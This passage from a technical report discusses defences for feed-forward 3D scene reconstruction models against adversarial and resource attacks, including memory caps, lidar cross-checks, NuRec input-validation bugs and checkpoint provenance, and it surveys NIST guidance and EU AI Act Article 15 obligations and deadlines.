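Feed-forward models are easier to protect than per-scene optimisation against attacks that drive up computation, because limiting the number and size of images also limits memory use. Meta measured VGGT-Ω's memory use at 6.7 GB for 10 images, 20.8 GB for 200 and 43.2 GB for 500, or about 0.075 GB per additional image at a fixed resolution. A service with 24 GB cards could avoid running out of memory by capping requests at 200 images of that resolution.

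Extra sensors help when they measure something the attacker cannot alter by changing the images. Instant-NuRec receives its camera poses separately from the images, but correct poses did not protect DepthSplat from attack.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would be a more useful check. It is not among Instant-NuRec's listed inputs, but many test vehicles carry it, and the October release of NuRec uses it to place traffic cones. A developer could compare the reconstructed surfaces with the laser measurements and reject any scene where the two disagree. The proof about consistency checks does not rule out such an outside reference. Xing and colleagues also suggest combining stereo with lidar, but did not test it.

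Ordinary input checks also matter. In its October 2026 release notes, NVIDIA reported that NuRec's rendering service accepted camera poses containing infinite or undefined numbers and returned a badly smeared image with the status "OK". NVIDIA advised users to check for such numbers themselves and planned a fix for the November release.

A second known issue is that if a request lists only the car that a developer wants to move, the service removes every other recorded road user from the picture and again reports "OK". A program that relied on the status would accept an unusable image or one with road users missing, even though neither fault involves an adversarial perturbation.

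Software updates can also change which weights a system uses. In September 2026, NVIDIA moved the default checkpoint for NuRec's colour-correction network from its own catalogue to a file on Hugging Face. After upgrading, users who relied on the default would get a different model unless they specified the old one, so they would also need to check the new file's origin and checksum.

### Guidance and legal duties

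The US standards institute NIST published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies altering a photograph to mislead a trained model as an evasion attack, and hiding a backdoor in the weights as a poisoning attack. The document gives developers a common vocabulary and describes possible protections and their limits. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum score for reconstruction models.

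Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article would therefore cover most attacks on feed-forward reconstruction, but it does not prescribe a perturbation budget or a particular test.

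A photo app would not normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a reconstruction model could if it were a safety component of certain regulated products. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval law, to which the EU is to add similar requirements. A simulator used only during development is even further from the scope of these requirements.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Developers can find the dates that apply to their product in the current text of the Act.
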